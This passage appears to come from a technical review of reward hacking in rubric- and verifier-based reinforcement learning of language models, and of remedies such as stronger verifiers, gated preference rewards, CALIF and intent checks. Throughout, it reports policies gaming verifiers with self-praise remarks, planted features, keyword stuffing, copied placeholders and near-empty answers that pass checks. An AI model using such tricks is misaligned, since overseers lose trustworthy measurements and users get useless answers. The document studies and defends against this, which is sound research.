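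xVerify differs from the other two verifiers in the table because it gives its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning first. Huang and colleagues argue that a deceptive answer can steer written reasoning toward the wrong conclusion, and that direct verdicts avoid this. When they trained a policy with xVerify-3B, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. A version of xVerify with only half a billion parameters was about as resistant to the deceptive answers, so size does not explain the result, but differences in training data might. Judging whether a refusal is judgmental also involves no known answer to compare with, and a direct verdict may be less accurate there.

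### Planting a known error

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which mistakes a verifier makes or when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a mistake of their own. Their testbed, CHERRL, uses the reward

$$r(x,y) = J(x,y) + \alpha\, b(y)$$

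where $J$ is a language model's score for how well the output meets its rubric. The bonus $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a feature that has nothing to do with quality, and 0 otherwise. The feature was the use of particular words, a certain layout, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the output itself. The formula has the same form as a preference reward plus a rule reward, except that the rule is worthless.

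The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with $\alpha = 0.5$ on instruction following and on medical conversations, with one planted feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the feature. They dated the onset of exploitation to the step at which the total reward had diverged from $J$ and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs. The table's odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful outputs during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful outputs.

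| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

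Training without a planted feature raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3 for instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 for medicine. All six policies that exploited a planted feature scored lower than the policies trained without one, and four scored below the untrained model.

On each task, the policy learned to use a feature sooner if that feature had been more common in good outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task reinforces the feature along with the good behaviour. This pattern is tentative because there were only three runs per task. On both tasks, the policy learned self-praise last, and self-praise did the most damage. A developer who ended a test run after 400 steps would have concluded that the verifier's tendency to reward self-praise was harmless.

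Once the policy had found a feature, its use usually spread quickly, but layout spread more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the required layout 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. The policy therefore probably had to learn to produce the layout as well as discover that it raised the reward. Changing $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 1 hardly affected how fast a feature spread after the policy started using it, so reducing a rule's weight may delay exploitation without slowing it once it begins.

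Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. It sees the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores, but not the separate values of $J$ and $b$. It compares outputs from early and late in training, guesses what feature the policy is exploiting, counts how often that feature occurs, and narrows down when it became common. The best version's estimates of when this happened were off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Two simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the runs. The comparison included only runs in which the policy exploited a single planted feature, so it did not test how often the agent would raise false alarms or how well it would handle several weaknesses at once.

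### Repairing the verifier

Using a stronger verifier is the best-supported remedy. In the medical and science runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B kept the exploitation rate from climbing. Each combination of verifier and field had only one run, but the results agree in both fields. The stronger verifier also improved HealthBench results by more than early stopping could have. Early stopping prevents later losses, but even at its best point, the policy trained with the weak verifier scored 0.293, compared with 0.319 for the one trained with the strong verifier.

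Training a verifier for its task has mixed results. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to check whether chatbot answers follow complex instructions. They first trained it on human verdicts with written reasons for about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding it for matching the human verdict. Its F1 score against human labels rose from 0.515 to 0.728, level with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. They report that policies exploited the original model when it served as the verifier and that the trained one was more robust, but they support this with examples rather than counts.

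This seems to conflict with the result in mathematics, where fine-tuning produced a verifier that the policy exploited. The two cases differ in model size, training data and task, so it is hard to say which difference matters. But in both, the developers trained the verifier for accuracy on ordinary outputs. That training doesn't teach a verifier to reject meaningless text, because ordinary outputs never contain it. Higher accuracy is therefore little evidence that a verifier will judge strange outputs correctly, and developers should test those separately.

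He and colleagues also dealt with self-praise directly. Early in their experiments, the policy added remarks to its answers saying that it had followed every instruction, and the verifier scored the answers as if this were true. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer contain no odd artifacts, such as long self-evaluations, and that its last sentence be complete. The paper reports, again from qualitative evidence, that these criteria fully solved the problem and that removing them brought back both the self-praise and overlong answers.

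The extra criteria probably had more effect because the reward was all-or-nothing, so the policy lost all of it whenever the verifier detected self-evaluation. With such a reward, the verifier's mistaken approval of one criterion also earns the policy nothing unless the answer passes all the others. The all-or-nothing reward does not by itself protect against self-praise, which makes the verifier approve all the criteria at once. In a separate comparison, training with the all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1% on the researchers' benchmark, compared with 53.6% for a reward equal to the share of criteria met. He and colleagues suspect that partial credit lets more of the verifier's errors affect training, but the benchmark also counts only answers that meet every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward.

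Adding criteria works only for exploits the developer knows about. A more general approach is to limit what the learned verifier decides and what information it gets. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, does this for a model that answers questions about images. If a criterion has an exact correct value, such as a time on a clock, a language model only extracts the value from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it cannot copy it. A language model judges the remaining criteria against a written reference. Neither model is given the image, because a model with the image might work out the answer itself and credit the policy with it.

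Yu and colleagues tested the design on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 defective ones they constructed. The last three columns of the table give the false acceptance rate for three types of defective answer.

| Design | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Built to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Verifier sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
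| No limits on what the verifier sees | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No coded check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The design without a coded check looks marginally best on ordinary answers, but every departure from the full design increased false acceptances of defective ones. The differences are only a few points, with 250 answers of each type, and the full design still accepted 18% of the answers built to deceive it. Yu and colleagues argue that small differences matter because training can reinforce the same mistake repeatedly. This is plausible, but they did not train policies with the weaker designs to see whether exploitation increased. Policies trained with their full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, on average over 15 benchmarks, than policies rewarded for the final answer alone. However, the full method also differed in its criteria and in how it combined scores, so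 the gain can't be attributed to the safeguards alone.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes what the verifier checks without changing the verifier itself. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the method randomly drops some criteria at every step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. This could discourage a policy from relying on a mistake that affects one criterion. It should help less against self-praise, which can lead the verifier to approve whichever criteria remain.

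### Does a preference reward prevent exploitation?

None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human comparisons. The rewards came from rubrics or correct answers, plus the planted bonus in CHERRL. The results therefore show what happens when little else competes with the verifier's reward. A developer who adds a rule reward to a preference reward may see less exploitation, or a different kind.

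Sparrow, Rule Based Rewards and AutoRule combined rule and preference rewards. But none of them used a stronger judge to recheck the outputs the verifier newly accepted as training went on, so they provide no exploitation rate to compare.

The added preference reward should help against crude exploits. Suppose a piece of meaningless text has a preference reward 5 lower than an ordinary answer that breaks the rule, and the verifier accepts only the meaningless text. With a rule weight of 2, the meaningless text's total reward is still 3 lower, so training does not favor it. The preference reward would probably also prevent the exploits that ruined the mathematics run, provided that the preference reward model gives strange text a low score. It may not, because, like the verifier, it learned from ordinary outputs.

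Most of the false credits in the medical and science runs were much subtler. An answer that covers half of a criterion, or only implies what it should state, may read as well as a compliant one, so the preference reward would do little to discourage it. The preference reward could even make the problem worse, because preference rewards often favour length and the answers in those runs also grew longer. In medicine, under the weak verifier, they grew to about four times their original length.

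CHERRL is the closest available test of whether a preference reward limits exploitation, because its score $J$ rewards quality while the bonus rewards something useless. The policy still exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. However, the bonus was large (0.5), and the quality score came from a language model with a rubric rather than from human preferences. A preference reward reduced the shortcuts in the image generators that Liang and colleagues trained, but did not eliminate them. A direct test would be to train the same policy with a weak verifier, once with a preference reward and once without, and compare the exploitation rates.

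## When the rules are met and the answer is still poor

A verifier can judge every output correctly while training makes the answers worse, because the rules leave out most of what makes an answer useful. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) gives an example in which the instructions require the whole answer to be an acrostic of the word "EXAMPLE". The user asks how many people in a sample of 250 should have allergies if one American in five does. The policy wrote only the seven letters, one per line. This satisfies the rule, so accepting it is correct, and a more accurate verifier would also accept it.

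In the earlier examples, judges without the rubrics disliked medical answers that scored well on them, and image generators drew the right objects on bare backgrounds. Learned models did some of the checking in both cases, so verifier error may have contributed. Coded checks on text, such as counting words or looking for a keyword, are almost always right, so a loss of quality there must come from what the rules omit.

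### Putting the constraint before the task

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts with 58 kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as writing two statements for every question. They also used GRPO to train models to follow constraints, with a reward that adds up the constraints met. One of these models, Tülu 3 8B, had already been trained with DPO.

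After training, the models tended to satisfy the constraints at the expense of the task. One prompt asked what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit, and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted passages. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never mentioned a price. GPT-4.1 rated how well the answers addressed the prompts, ignoring the constraints, and scored the original model higher than the trained one.

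Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy adds a preference reward, but only for outputs that have earned something from the verifier. Let $V$ be the verifier's reward, $S$ the preference reward and $t$ a threshold. The final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > t\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le t\\ V & \text{if } V \le 0\end{cases}$$

They set $t$ to 7, about the average score their preference reward model gives. The preference reward applies only if an answer meets at least one constraint, so a well-written answer that meets none gets no credit for its quality. One is enough, even when the prompt has several constraints, because $V$ is a sum.

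| Training of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier reward and gated preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference reward prevented most of the fall on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general quality. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the loss in instruction following as slight, but the policy kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The combined run lasted 1,100 steps with 8 outputs per prompt, while their usual runs lasted around 2,000 steps with 16 outputs, so shorter training may explain some of the lost gain.

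### How much quality is lost

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured constraint satisfaction and response quality separately. Constraint satisfaction is the share of IFBench prompts for which the program finds that the answer meets every constraint. Response quality is a language model's rating, from 1 to 10, of how well the answer handles the request, apart from the constraints.

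They found the same pattern in models that other developers had released. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote little more than the digits 0 to 4, which satisfied the constraint but scored 2.00. Among the leading models they tested, those that met more constraints tended to give poorer answers. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 models they compared, the version trained with verified rewards met more constraints but answered less well than the version from the preceding DPO stage. The verified-reward training also covered other tasks, so constraint checking may not account for the whole decline.

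In their own experiments, which isolate the effect better, they trained five policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on Pyatkin and colleagues' data. With the verifier reward alone, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a good explanation is harder to write if no word may appear twice, and the rating does not adjust for this. Yoon and colleagues therefore also compared quality on prompts where both the original and the trained policy met the constraints. Quality still fell by 1.26 points. The difficulty of the constraints cannot explain this drop, because the original policy had met them with better answers. The formula for the ideal policy does not predict it either, since a rule reward does not change how that policy chooses among accepted outputs. The KL penalty in these runs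 was very weak ($\beta = 0.001$), and training evidently ended far from that ideal.

Empty answers are often short. One trained policy, asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, answered "config". *LIFT* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on a similar coded reward cut the median answer from 114 words to 18 in 390 steps. But a minimum word count can produce long, empty answers, as the flower shop answer shows, so a developer who only watches for shrinking answers will miss some cases.

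### Rewarding answers that suit the request

Yoon and colleagues' repair, called CALIF, starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and answer $y$,

$$p(y\mid x,c) \;\propto\; p(c\mid y,x)\;p(y\mid x)$$

The verifier reward stands in for the first factor, the probability that the answer meets the constraints. No part of the reward represents the second factor, which is how likely the answer would be given the same request without constraints. The KL penalty doesn't supply it either, because the reference model's prompt includes the constraints.

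An obvious fix is to give a bonus for the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, that the reference model assigns to the answer when its prompt contains only the request. However, repetitive text is easy to predict and so has a high log-probability. CALIF therefore sets bounds. Before training, the reference model writes one answer with the constraints in its prompt and one without. Their average log-probabilities, both calculated from the request alone, are $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. If $\bar v$ is the share of constraints met, the reward is

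$$r = \begin{cases}\bar v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0\\ \bar v + b\,\mathbf{1}[\bar v > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1\end{cases}$$

with a bonus $b$ of 0.1. An answer earns the bonus if it suits the request at least as well as the original model's constrained attempt. It earns nothing if it is more predictable than the original model's unconstrained answer. (If $\ell_0$ happens to exceed $\ell_1$, there is no bonus, and the upper limit still applies.)

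Averaged over the five policies, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6%, while response quality stayed about the same, at 4.59. CALIF kept 43% of the gain in compliance. The table shows tests of CALIF's components on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
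| Verifier and unbounded likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

With the unbounded bonus, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers instead of empty ones. Without the lower bound, it again wrote very short answers. Increasing the KL penalty to $\beta = 0.05$ restored quality to 3.98, but constraint satisfaction was then 23.0%, hardly above the starting level.

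The size of the bonus, $b$, mattered little. CALIF preserved quality at every value from 0.001 to 1. GRPO's normalisation may explain this, because the size of the bonus cancels out in groups where nothing else varies.

Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the bonus to answers that a language model rated above a threshold. This resembles Pyatkin and colleagues' gate, but it uses a judge instead of the preference reward model, gives a much smaller bonus and does not penalise poor answers. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the two policies tested produced higher-rated answers than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95) but met the constraints slightly less often. The quality scores favour the judge because training and evaluation used the same rating instructions. CALIF takes less compute, since it needs at most one extra pass through a reference model that is already in memory.

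CALIF rewards answers for resembling the reference model's answers, which is useful only if those answers were good. If the reference model tends to lecture people who ask for malware, a lecturing refusal falls well within the bounds. A preference reward can correct such habits, while CALIF mainly keeps constraint training from making the answers worse.

### A production model

The acrostic came from work on a model that serves more than 200 internal applications at T-Tech, mostly in Russian. Tsymboi and colleagues had reviewers classify 2,500 failed responses by main fault, and in 37.9% of them it was a broken instruction or formatting requirement. The developers generated 26,000 training examples with constraints that code can check.

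Training with DPO on this data did not improve constraint following, and it made answers about 1.5 times as long. Switching to GRPO with a verifier reward quickly raised measured compliance, but answers kept getting shorter until many were useless.

Other teams have also had trouble with DPO on checked constraints. In *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), DPO left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 71.5% on IFEval, compared with 72.6% before training. Even with 64 sampled answers per instruction, only 20% of the instructions yielded both a passing and a failing answer to form a pair. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO on the same prompts and checks. Starting from the Tülu model already trained with DPO, more DPO lowered IFEval from 81.1% to 79.7%, while GRPO raised it to 89.7%. DPO did help on IFBench, though, and in Hong and colleagues' STAIF experiments it raised IFEval by nearly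 ten points when much stronger models wrote the preferred answers. DPO can work, but it seems to depend more than GRPO on the supply of good pairs.

To stop the collapse, Tsymboi and colleagues adopted Pyatkin and colleagues' formula with one change, replacing its single threshold with a separate one for each prompt. Each threshold is the average preference reward of eight answers from a larger model, Qwen3-235B. Preference rewards are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. With a single threshold, every answer to one prompt might pass and every answer to another might fail, and better writing would not receive a higher reward in either case.

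After fine-tuning and before any repairs, an 8-billion-parameter model met 76.5% of the constraints in a Russian version of IFEval. Thresholds from the larger model raised this to 80.2%, thresholds from the fine-tuned model itself to 79.3%, and a simple length penalty to 79.4%. A penalty based on a language model's rating left it almost unchanged at 76.4%. These figures measure only compliance, which was not the problem, so they don't show which repair produced the most useful answers.

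Training the 32-billion-parameter model with the repaired reward raised its score on the Russian IFEval from 0.787 to 0.827. On general requests, its score rose from 92.5 to 94.9 on a public benchmark but fell from 66.0 to 64.3 on one built from the company's own traffic. The collapse no longer occurred, but constraint training still did not reliably improve everyday answers.

For the final product, the developers trained three separate models, one with a preference reward and a length penalty, one on constraints and one on calling software tools, and then merged their weights. The merged model scored 0.799 on the Russian IFEval and 69.6 on the company benchmark. A single run on all three kinds of prompt, each with its own reward, reached 0.770 and 70.3. The merged model followed constraints better than the model from the single run, but not as well as the one specialised in constraints.

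### Checking whether the answer does what the user wanted

Guo and colleagues add another verifier, *IntentCheck*, which uses a language model to infer what the user wants and check whether the answer provides it. The reward is 1 only if the answer passes both this check and the ordinary verifier, which combines code with a learned judge. For example, if the instruction is to write a blog title in double angle brackets, an answer that copies the placeholder "<<title>>" passes the code check but fails the intent check.

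They also wrote *trip wires*, instructions designed to elicit such shortcuts. A program checks the answers for known tricks, such as copied placeholders, dummy list entries or a letter repeated to fill a word count. The *hack rate* is the share of these instructions for which it finds at least one trick. The results never enter the reward, so training does not teach the policy to evade the detector. But the program finds only the tricks on its list, and a low hack rate doesn't mean that the answers are good.

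Guo and colleagues report that the intent check lowered the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. Training on coded checks alone raised the rate to as much as 65.74%, and a KL penalty did not prevent high rates. The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 72.6% to 83.7% and left its average on 12 general benchmarks almost unchanged (67.2%, compared with 67.0%). When the 7B model served as its own judge, that average fell to 64.7%, so the check seems to need a capable judge.

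They object to mixing in a preference reward, arguing that it trades instruction following against general performance without removing the cause of the hacking. Pyatkin and colleagues' results do look like such a trade. But the intent check also lowers the IFEval score. Without it, a policy reached 90.0%, more than the full method achieved with either the 7B model or a 32B one (87.4%).

In both cases the cost may be partly an illusion, because IFEval and IFBench count empty answers as successes. A policy that stops writing them loses points without losing any useful ability. A fairer test counts only answers that meet the constraints and also deal with the request. AdvancedIF, the benchmark of He and colleagues, comes close, since its human-written criteria cover both. Yoon and colleagues report the share of answers that met every criterion:

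| Training reward | Tülu 3 8B | Qwen3-4B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 41.1% |
| Verifier only | 28.4% | 44.6% |
| Verifier and bonus from the policy's original model as judge | 30.2% | 44.2% |
| Verifier and bonus from a stronger judge | 28.9% | 46.9% |
| CALIF | 32.9% | 46.2% |

The standard deviations over three evaluations range from 0.3 to 2.5 points, so many of these differences are uncertain. But no policy trained with a quality bonus scored below its starting level, and the best bonuses led to higher scores than the verifier reward alone. If a quality signal only improved one ability by weakening another, this combined score should not improve. These results weaken the objection but don't settle it, because the table does not include a preference reward model.

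### Sum, gate or intent check

Simply adding preference and rule rewards, as Rule Based Rewards and AutoRule do, lets an answer's quality make up for a broken rule, which a gate would prevent. Suppose a user asks for instructions of at most 100 words on reporting a phishing email, and the policy writes three answers. The rule reward is 1 for staying within the limit, and the gate uses Pyatkin and colleagues' formula with a threshold of 0.

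| Answer | Preference reward | Sum, $\lambda = 1$ | Sum, $\lambda = 3$ | Gate | Intent check and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, 104 words | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Adequate, 90 words | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| "Report it." | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a rule weight of 1, the sum ranks the excellent answer first despite its four extra words. With a weight of 3, it ranks the adequate answer first and the excellent one second, which is probably what the user would want. The gate ranks the excellent answer last, below "Report it." The sum would do the same only with a weight above 5. The intent check treats the excellent answer and the useless one as equally bad.

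A gate is too harsh for a word limit, though it would be right for a ban on supplying malware. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) uses one for a search assistant and warns that if rewards are simply added together, a model can gain from easy signals such as length while neglecting factual consistency.

The schemes also differ in how much they reward quality among compliant answers. When the rewards are summed, a better answer always gets a higher reward, which encourages good writing but also gives the policy a reason to exploit the preference reward model without limit. Pyatkin and colleagues' gate gives the same reward to any answer above the threshold, so the policy has no incentive to score higher. The intent check tests only whether the answer accomplishes the task.

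On hard prompts, every answer in a GRPO group may break the rule, and a gate then gives the policy nothing to learn from. A sum still gives a signal, but it comes entirely from the preference reward, at full strength regardless of the weights. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows this for weighted sums of a main and a secondary reward. If people prefer answers that break the rule, a sum would train the policy toward violations on the prompts where it already fails.
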